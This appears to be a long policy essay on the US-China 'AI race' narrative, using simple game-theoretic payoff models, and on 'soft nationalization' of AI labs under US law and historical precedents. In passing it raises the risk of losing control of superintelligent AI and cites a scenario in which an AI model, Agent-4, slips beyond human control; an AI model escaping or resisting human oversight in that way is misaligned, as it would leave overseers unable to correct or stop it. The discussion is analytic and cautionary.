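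A literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, finds that this framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI's military uses as essential to national security. If so, the companies may have been promoting the idea of a race to people who already partly believed it.

Researchers could measure part of the effect with a survey experiment. They could give some people an article about a race with China, give others the same facts without mentioning a race, and compare what each group would let the government do. But a small group of officials decides on chip exports and military budgets, and the public might react quite differently from them.

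Aschenbrenner's critics also argue that Congress would be unlikely to appropriate the trillions of dollars in his forecast unless it believed national survival was at stake, so by spreading that belief he may be reducing the time the world has to prepare. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024 because the leading companies, without waiting for Congress, are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI, as The Wire China notes.

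### A commission asks for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the top recommendation of its annual report. This comes close to a textbook securitizing move, because a body with authority asked the legislature for something far outside ordinary technology policy.

In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's report on the day it came out and found no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommended racing to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI", and Reuters printed this without a challenge. Lovely found nothing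 in the report to support Helberg's claim, only summaries of China's wish for an AI industry that could survive American restrictions.

Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI as a model. In a single sentence, it defined AGI both as AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission should have made clear which it meant, since it wanted a wartime effort to build AGI.

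The mistakes make the commission look careless, but it could still be right about China. Lovely argued only that anyone with solid evidence of a race would presumably have put it in the report, not that China was holding back. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

By the audience test, the commission had not succeeded by the end of 2024. That December, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that calls for such a project were gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most of Washington still wanted only a general technological advantage over China. But Helberg's own career prospered. He became an under secretary of state, and Transformer also describes him as an adviser to the head of Palantir.

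The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Lovely with more evidence that China was not racing, and with a question for people who want America to race. Gwern cited Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing and reported that nobody there was interested in an AI arms race. Hsu said the Chinese were confident that they could copy any breakthrough within a few years and make more money from it. These are one visitor's impressions, but a China hawk might have been expected to report the opposite.

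Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it won. Gwern argued that winning would be easy because nobody else was racing, but that an American AGI would prove AGI was possible and China would start its own program at once. The United States would then have perhaps a year or two. It could sabotage or bomb the Chinese program, sell China a license, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thought that people who could not say which of these they intended had no reason to race.

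Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of safety if it gives up its own project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. China would have to refrain from starting a war to stop the American project, and then either accept Washington's terms or be weak enough for Washington to disarm it with tolerable losses.

### When a rival's beliefs can start a race

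The evidence so far is about Americans persuading other Americans. Whether American talk can also push China into a race depends on what each side thinks it would gain by racing, as a small invented example shows.

Two states each choose whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. A state that races alone wins, but it has a chance r of losing control of its AI. Winning is worth 6 to that state if it keeps control and 0 if it doesn't, so racing alone is worth 6(1 − r) on average. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

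| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6(1 − r) | 2 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 6(1 − r)p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is greater than 1/(3r).

If r is 1/2, racing alone is worth 3. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so a state will hold back if it trusts its rival enough, which here means p above 2/3. At p = 0.75, holding back is worth 3 and racing 2.75. If a series of alarming speeches then lowers p to 0.5, holding back is worth only 2 and racing 2.5, so the state races. Its rival sees this and races too, because racing is now worth 2 to it and holding back 0. The speeches have started a race that leaves both states with 2 instead of 4, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

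If r is 1/6, racing alone is worth 5, so racing is the better choice whether the rival races (2 against 0) or holds back (5 against 4). Alarming or reassuring speeches would then make no difference, because both sides already have reason to race.

The states are in a trust dilemma if r is above 1/3 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. So whether talk alarms a rival into racing depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, or at least on how dangerous leaders think it is. A president who believes alignment is easy will behave as if r were small, even if it is large.

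This also makes the effect of *AI 2027* harder to judge. A reader may finish it more convinced that China will race, which lowers p, but more afraid that the winner will lose control, which raises r. If p falls to 0.5 and r rises from 0.5 to 0.7, holding back is still slightly better than racing (2 against 1.9). A forecast that mentions the race but plays down the danger would have a worse effect, because it would lower p without raising r.

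The example is crude. In particular, it fixes the value of a mutual race at 2, although two states rushing at once might well be more likely to lose control than one. If a mutual race were worth only 1 and r were 1/2, a state would hold back whenever p was above 1/2.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. They grant two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions: that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then try to show that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

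They argue first that a race could lead to war. If China understood that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a strong reason to attack American datacenters or chip plants first. China might not attack if it failed to understand what was coming, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had enough of a lead to slow down for safety. If China could steal the American model, the race would help China. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would give China more reason to attack.

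Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control over AI is more likely in a world where superintelligence is worth racing for, though they take no position on how likely it is. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in what AI can do, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A sudden leap would also leave researchers the least time to work out how to control the AI. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would give a handful of Americans the means to seize power at home, and so might destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend.

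In the invented example, r covers only loss of control. If it also covered war and the end of democracy, it would be larger, and a trust dilemma would be more plausible. But Katzke and Futerman go too far when they say that a "non-negligible" probability of these disasters is enough. If r were 0.1, racing alone would still be worth 5.4, and both states would race. In a similar case that they describe themselves, the United States is 90% sure it can control superintelligence and sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It will go ahead if it cares about its own survival. So whether they are right about the trust dilemma depends on how large the dangers are, which their assumptions alone do not establish.

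Their payoffs make restraint look like an easy choice. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone (if their table is read to fit their definition of a trust dilemma). A state should then hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1 in 9. This is why they think a treaty could work even if inspectors sometimes missed violations. But the result depends on the low value they give to racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so.

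Katzke and Futerman are more convincing on how states could build trust. Arms control often fails because the inspections that would catch cheating would also reveal military secrets. They think this problem is easier to solve for superintelligence than for AI in general, because building superintelligence would require enormous datacenters, which satellites can see, and a state could keep its military AI elsewhere. They admit that verification would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

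Talk matters in their account because it gives rivals information. They point to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI and looks forward to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a reader in Beijing or Moscow could reasonably take this as a plan to make the collapse of America's rivals permanent.

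### Two related arguments

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs they think supporters of racing assume. Mutual restraint is worth 3, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Its lead may be too small to dominate rivals, who can also steal its model or sabotage its datacenters.

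They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is strictly true but doesn't help them much. With these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. To get a real trust dilemma, they need to make mutual restraint worth more than winning alone, and they do offer reasons to think it is. They point out that extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance, though they leave this out of the payoffs, and they think cooperation would bring its own benefits.

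Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about self-fulfilling prophecy does not depend on the exact numbers. They argue that America's choice to race affects China's, whereas supporters of racing often assume that China will race regardless and conclude that America must too. If the United States races, China may conclude that it must race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint was never possible. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. In 2025 they saw little government money going into the most advanced AI, researchers still moving between countries, and companies publishing the weights of leading models, none of which they would expect in a real race.

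Rendall and colleagues updated the argument in October 2026, by which time President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of the AI. They think that only Washington is promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that doing so could provoke Beijing into joining one. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed China to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips on certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first.

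Rendall and colleagues' most useful suggestion is that the United States share methods for aligning AI with China, as it shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This would make a Chinese accident less likely and would show, by action rather than speeches, that America was not trying to win whatever the consequences. In the invented example, it would lower r, the risk for whoever won the race, and raise China's estimate of p. These effects work against each other, because a lower r makes racing alone more attractive.

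The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote the 2026 paper with a third author, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for part of their case that China is not racing. The works are better read as one line of argument developed over several years than as independent findings.

### What would happen without the talk

The simplest reply is that the United States and China would be rivals even without talk of a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that AI competition between the two is inevitable for now. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted in 2018 that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, such as China's announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI. A government that worries about Chinese missiles and cyberattacks has reason to restrict advanced chips even if it is not thinking about AGI. The Biden administration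 imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

But those controls are difficult to separate from the talk. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces them largely to two sources. One is "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Some of the officials who prepared the controls had worked on advanced AI and its risks before entering government. So without the talk there would probably still have been chip controls, though perhaps narrower ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that the talk can turn this kind of rivalry into a race to superintelligence.

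A second reply is that governments pay more attention to what their rivals do than to what they say. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls and China's escalating responses feed each other. Beijing can learn more about Washington's intentions from chip controls than from a newspaper advertisement, because the controls reduce American companies' sales. The critics also weaken their own argument when they show that the race story is a sales pitch, because Chinese leaders then have less reason to be frightened by it.

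The critics can answer that the talk reaches Beijing through American policy. A Chinese official may ignore what a chief executive says about China but cannot ignore an export ban the executive helped bring about. Official documents can have a similar effect. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is only one secondhand remark, but it describes the mechanism the critics propose.

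The hardest objection to this case is that a warning can be both true and self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a set of Cambridge essays whose contributors argue that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfill itself. That may be so, but accuracy still matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to give the warning. If China is likely to race, keeping quiet could leave the United States with the worst outcome.

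Suppose that in the invented example China will hold back with a probability of only 0.5, but Washington believes the probability is 0.75. With r at 1/2, correcting this mistake causes Washington to race. If China's choice is already settled, the correction raises Washington's expected payoff from 2 to 2.5. But if China was undecided and races because Washington does, both get 2, which is no more than Washington could have expected from holding back. Aschenbrenner thinks China will recognize the importance of superintelligence whatever Americans say about it. His critics think Beijing is still undecided and is paying attention to what Americans say.

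## The case that governments will steer AI labs without owning them

Soft nationalization is a middle position that took shape in 2024 as a reply to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Its supporters accept his premise that Washington will not leave superintelligence to private companies, but doubt that it will start a single national project. They expect officials to respond to each new national security concern with a measure that seems strong enough, and to add another if that proves inadequate. Officials might require reports, station inspectors in the labs, restrict who can buy a model, or claim a seat on a company's board. They would take ownership only as a last resort.

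On this view, the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent because AI, unlike the bomb in 1941, already has tens of thousands of workers, more than a trillion dollars of private money and customers throughout the economy. People who predict soft nationalization do not necessarily favor it.

### Stages and triggers

The Cairo Review set out a detailed version of this case in June 2026, in which American control grows in three stages. In the first, visibility, officials learn what the labs are building through compulsory reports, model tests, disclosure of large computing clusters and notice of accidents. In the second, conditional permission, they gain access to training runs and a say over who may use a dangerous model and whether a lab may release its weights. In the third, operational integration, labs develop some models inside classified programs and come to depend on defense and intelligence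 contracts, while the government directs some of their computing capacity and gives them priority for chips and power. Government ownership becomes a serious option only if these measures fall short or there is a crisis.

Events have not followed this order, because integration moved ahead of visibility. Claude was already being used in classified systems when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic in early 2026. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement, which had been one source of visibility, and federal testing of new models was voluntary. The stages therefore work better as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable.

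The Cairo Review also names four triggers that could push Washington to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier. The pressure is greater if the lab itself says that general release would be unsafe.
- Officials lose sight of what is happening, because they hear about a major training run too late or cannot evaluate the model themselves.
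- The military comes to depend on advanced models for cyber operations, targeting or warning of attack, and wants guaranteed access and the power to override the lab.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has joined advanced models to its armed forces in a threatening way.

Only the geopolitical shock requires action by a foreign rival. A government could greatly increase its control over AI labs because of what American models can do, or because its generals rely on them. This forecast therefore depends less on a race than *AI 2027* does, although rivalry with China makes officials more likely to treat any new capability as a security matter.

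### Why a government might prefer to steer

A government that bought an AI lab would get its model weights and its contracts for computing power, but the researchers who know how to build the next model could resign. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. It applies at least as strongly in the United States, where the government has fewer ways to make people stay.

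A government takeover could also drive away private money. Customers around the world pay for the labs' models, and investors finance datacenters in the hope of profit. After a takeover, Congress might have to replace much of this money, and foreign companies might hesitate to rely on a model owned by the US government. Steering can drive customers away too. The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable American restrictions make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive.

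A takeover would also be hard to confine to one lab. Several labs train and run their models on computers owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Google DeepMind is part of a company that also sells advertising and phones. A government that seized only a lab might have to rent computers from the lab's former competitors. The same dependence helps a government that steers labs without owning them, because a few cloud providers can monitor many models. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the possible weakness in Fable 5 before the restrictions of June 2026.

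Buying AI labs would also be expensive. The Pentagon's entire request for DPA funding in fiscal 2027 was about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A company worth $1 trillion, less than Google or Microsoft, would cost more than 30 times as much.

The labs want things from the government, including contracts, building permits, electricity and permission to sell abroad, so officials can bargain with them. The Trump administration says it likes to work this way. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

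All these reasons concern the drawbacks of taking over the labs, and governments accept enormous drawbacks when they think survival is at stake. The drawbacks make a takeover unlikely in ordinary times, but they would deter governments much less in the months after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid.

### What US law allows

No single statute puts the president in command of an AI lab. In September 2026, Trump said existing laws were enough to rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested these Cold War tools on the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

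Trump had the Defense Production Act (DPA) in mind. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), written after the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against the company, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes a routine use of the act's Title I from two much more ambitious ones. The routine use is the priority order, which a company must fill before anyone else's, so a lab short of computing capacity would have to serve the Pentagon first. Agencies issue these orders regularly, including for software. The more ambitious uses let the president require a company to accept a contract, or allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense needs. The government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have hardly used it since, so its limits are uncertain.

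The main doubt is whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already make. If the Pentagon wanted a model without the lab's contractual limits on its use, officials could argue that it is the same model on different terms of sale. The lab could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it sells the unrestricted version to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government here. An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. Such an order would also raise the unsettled question of whether training a model is speech that the First Amendment protects.

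The government may get what it wants without winning that argument. Disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, so a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene quickly. A credible threat might lead the lab to make concessions before the government issues any order.

Today's Defense Production Act would not clearly support the forced sale of computing power in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Officials might use the act's allocation power to direct how companies use their datacenters, but forcing a sale would go further, so the story depends on the companies' agreement not to sue.

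Title VII of the DPA lets the government demand information. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied on this power, not on Title I. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any model then known, to report on their training plans, protection of model weights and safety tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was ready to enforce the requirement by January 2024. An official who read an alarming test result could not use this power to block the model's release.

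Under an extension in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. When the act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, so a long gap seems unlikely, and changes to the act are more plausible. A House bill approved 41–0 in committee would restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents can declare a national emergency on their own, so this might restrain them less than it appears to.

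Export controls are harder for a lab to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The Commerce Department can require a license to send technology abroad. It can also count it as an export when someone shows that technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States, unless the person is a permanent resident or has certain other protection. This could give the department influence over who works on a model at labs with many foreign researchers. In January 2025 the department announced license requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

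These controls do not let officials decide what Americans do with a model within the United States. They generally do not cover published technology, so officials can do little with them once a lab has released its weights. Online access is a gray area. Foreign customers can use a model while its weights stay on the company's servers, and the department has traditionally not treated such services as exports. But a rule about foreigners can affect everyone, as the worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

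The government needs no special power to influence labs through procurement. It can refuse to buy from a lab that rejects its terms. In January 2026, the defense secretary told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. The government can also label a supplier a supply chain risk, which discourages other contractors from using it. But these conditions bind only companies that want the business, so a lab that earns most of its money elsewhere can refuse them, at least until the government starts to punish it in other ways.

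US secrecy law has a large gap for AI. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. They can classify work that a lab does under a defense contract, but not research that the lab funds and carries out itself. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret as soon as it is created, even by a private person, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions, but only when someone applies for a patent, so a lab can avoid it by keeping its methods as trade secrets.

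An emergency gives the president more powers, though most of them concern foreigners. Once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could use it to cut off foreign customers or investors, but it would be a weak legal basis for running an American company. The Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026, which suggests that judges will not accept every new use of the act.

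A few older laws do allow seizure. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over and operate a plant that refuses an order for goods Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. The Communications Act lets him take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether a model counts as a "good" or a datacenter as a communication facility. This matters because the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 on the grounds that Congress had not authorized it.

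US property law gives officials a financial reason to steer AI labs rather than seize them. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually market value, when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. This requirement rarely stops a taking, since the owner's normal remedy is to sue for payment afterward. When a rule only reduces a property's value, courts decide whether compensation is due by weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and owners often lose. A government can therefore restrict who uses a model for little or nothing, while buying the lab that made it could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

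These powers are weakest over the pace of AI development. Officials have several ways to intervene in a lab's dealings with customers, its employment of foreign staff and its government work. But none of the powers clearly lets them order a lab to halt a training run it funds itself, except perhaps by allocating the lab's computers to someone else. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge over whether to stop using Agent-4. Under current law, a government would need the lab's consent or a new statute to stop its use.

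### Too weak, or already too much

Aschenbrenner would say that such a government would still be catching up when it mattered most. He expects automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year or less. Biden's reporting requirement shows how slow the ordinary process can be. Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

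Emergency action can be much faster, as the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 demonstrated. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore stronger on security than on speed. The government can cut off a lab's customers with one order, but protecting the lab's weights from Chinese intelligence takes years. It can also readily impose security duties only where it has a contract. On November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat lab security as a national responsibility and not a private business decision. Gradual control could leave the labs open to theft during the period when theft would do the most harm.

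Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and a "soft" kind, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He thinks markets find out which ideas work by letting many companies try, whereas officials who co-own a lab will start choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

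His argument is about what governments should do, so it and the forecast could both be right. It also allows some of the control in the forecast, since a safety test that every lab must pass is a generally applicable rule. It counts more strongly against special deals with favored companies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, similarly complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. If that is right, it gives us a fairly good reason to expect soft nationalization, as well as a good reason to dislike it.

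### How the forecast could fail

The soft nationalization thesis is hard to test because almost any outcome fits it. Each new rule seems to confirm it, and if the government seized a lab tomorrow, supporters of the thesis could say that a crisis had made this last resort necessary. The name also implies more state control than the evidence supports. Airlines and drug companies are subject to licenses, inspections and government approval of what they sell, yet few people would say that the United States has nationalized them, even softly.

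The forecast fails if, by the end of 2028, the government owns most of a leading lab, appoints its chief executive or has forced the leading labs to merge. That deadline is reasonable because Aschenbrenner expects The Project by 2027 or 2028. A preceding crisis should not excuse the failure, because the forecast's central claim is that lesser measures will satisfy the government in nearly every crisis. A minority stake with no say over the company would not count against the forecast.

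The forecast could also fail because governments gain too little control. That would be the case if models cross dangerous thresholds and, by the same date, officials still have no binding power over release, security or customers. It would also be the case if labs can refuse the government's requests without losing anything. What looked like growing control would then have been only consultation. The repeal of one order would be consistent with the forecast, but a lasting retreat by the government would not.

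Secrecy makes these tests harder to apply. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and lawmakers were criticizing its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". By October, AI models were subject to a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not published, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). Outsiders can see whether a lab has released a model, but they can't always tell whether the lab was free to refuse the government's terms.

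## What earlier arms races and government takeovers show

People who argue about state control of AI and a race with China often draw on a few twentieth-century episodes. Aschenbrenner models The Project on the building of the atomic bomb, while some of his critics expect a repeat of the "missile gap". These comparisons depend on claims that in the past states seized decisive technologies, feared rivals really were racing, and whoever arrived first won.

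### How the United States got the bomb

Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939 because he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have an atomic bomb, as Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. The work was still only research on October 9, 1941, when Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. In November, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million.

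Roosevelt approved the report on January 19, 1942, in a handwritten note advising Bush to keep it in his own safe, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. *The Manhattan Project*, a summary from the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, dates his approval of full-scale production plants to December 28, 1942, more than a year after Pearl Harbor. So even in wartime, the government took more than three years to get from Einstein's letter to building the factories.

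The army took charge because Bush and his colleague James Conant realized that their civilian committee did not have the resources for full-scale construction, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government owned the land, the plants and the uranium, but companies and universities ran most of the sites under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A subsidiary of Kodak ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. DuPont's executives were reluctant to sign because critics had called the company a war profiteer after the First World War, but they agreed.

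The government therefore created an industry and hired companies to run it, rather than taking over an existing one. The government's control was tightest after the war, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it a monopoly on bomb material and reactors. In 1954, once companies had a civilian use for reactors, Congress let them own reactors.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) explain why a government with enough money could start building an atomic bomb in 1942 but not in 1932. In 1932, even spending 40% of GDP would probably not have produced one within three years, because nobody knew how to break the problem into parts. By 1942, physicists could list the parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and give each to a different team. Governments can also misjudge when a problem has reached this stage. Between 1983 and 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent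 about $100 million a year pursuing roughly what people now call AGI, decades too early.

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of GDP, which Levin and Maas calculated would be about $80 billion a year in 2020. They wrongly expected an AGI project of that size to be beyond private companies, since no AI lab then had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget. Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments to AI investment at more than $800 billion a year. Much of this pays for serving customers rather than research, but companies can now afford the kind of attempt that only the government could afford in 1942.

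### When Washington did seize companies

The US government has taken over many private companies, mostly during the world wars. It ran the railroads from December 1917 to March 1920 and the telephone and telegraph networks for a year from August 1918. In the Second World War it seized dozens of plants, mines and rail lines, usually to end a labor dispute. Soldiers took over an aircraft factory in California in June 1941, before the country entered the war, and in 1944 they carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office. A few seizures were a response to poor performance. For example, the navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster in 1942 because it was badly run and delivering too few planes.

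In most of these cases the government wanted a company to go on making what it already made. Workers returned to the same machines, often under the same managers, and the owners got the business back within months or a few years. Taking over an AI lab to change what it trained, or to make it stop, would be much harder. So while the wartime seizures are good evidence that a government can take legal possession of a company overnight, they are poor evidence that it can then direct frontier research.

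Radio is a closer match for AI, because it was new, strategically important and partly in private hands. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the navy took control of private wireless stations. After the war it asked Congress to make its control permanent, but Congress refused. Navy officers then encouraged General Electric to create an American-owned company, the Radio Corporation of America, so that a British firm would not dominate the business. An admiral represented the government at the new company's board meetings. The navy thus ended up steering a private company, much as supporters of the soft nationalization thesis expect the government to do with AI.

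The steel case of 1952 is the main legal obstacle to a seizure without Congress. That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike, arguing that a stoppage would endanger soldiers. The companies' own presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes. In an opinion that later courts have relied on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

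An AI lab could use the same argument, but it might win too late. The steel case took eight weeks, and the government held the mills for nearly all of that time. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last chance to keep control about two months after the committee's vote on Agent-4. A court that moved as fast as the 1952 court could still return a lab to its owners only after officials had made the decisions that mattered.

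### Where control stayed partial

Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), compares how the US government dealt with aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. The government's clearest failure was in cryptography. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign counterparts had nearly all the expertise. In 1976, two Stanford researchers published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and researchers at MIT soon made the idea practical.

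The NSA tried to regain control of cryptography research. It told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the public research, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive authority over the field, but backed down when an official challenged this. An NSA employee warned the organizers of a conference that presenting papers on encryption could break the law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency had secrecy orders placed on two outsiders' patent applications, then withdrew both orders after a public outcry.

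In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities decode them. The official notice drew 320 comments, all but two of them negative. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices with the chip to get the market started, and other buyers took fewer than 8,000. Export controls on encryption lasted longer, because American companies could not avoid them as easily. But foreign competitors were selling strong encryption, and in January 2000 the administration gave up most of the controls.

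The government lost most of its public fights over cryptography, though the FBI thought the export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption. The NSA had more success with companies that were willing to cooperate quietly. It persuaded IBM to cut the key length of the first national encryption standard by more than half, which made messages easier to break. Much later, according to Reuters, it paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weak random number generator the default in its products. The public record probably misses some of the government's control over AI labs too.

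Leung thinks a technology's origins and its customers help explain such differences. Aerospace began as a defense technology, and its companies still depend on government contracts, so they rarely resist what the government wants. Biotechnology began with civilian research, and officials mostly tried to help it grow until the anthrax letters of 2001 made them worry about misuse. Leung admits that three cases are too few to show whether defense origins lead to tighter control. Three years before the main chip controls, she predicted that the government would try harder to control AI and would use export controls to do so.

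### Which of these AI resembles

| Technology | Who had the expertise | Who paid | Civilian market | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | University scientists and industrial engineers | The government | None | Owned the plants and hired companies to run them |
| Radio, 1917–20 | Companies and the navy | Both | Small | Took control in wartime, then steered |
| Steel, 1952 | Companies | Companies | Very large | Seized the mills and lost in court |
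| Aerospace, from 1957 | Government agencies and contractors | Mostly the government at first | Small at first | Steered as the main customer |
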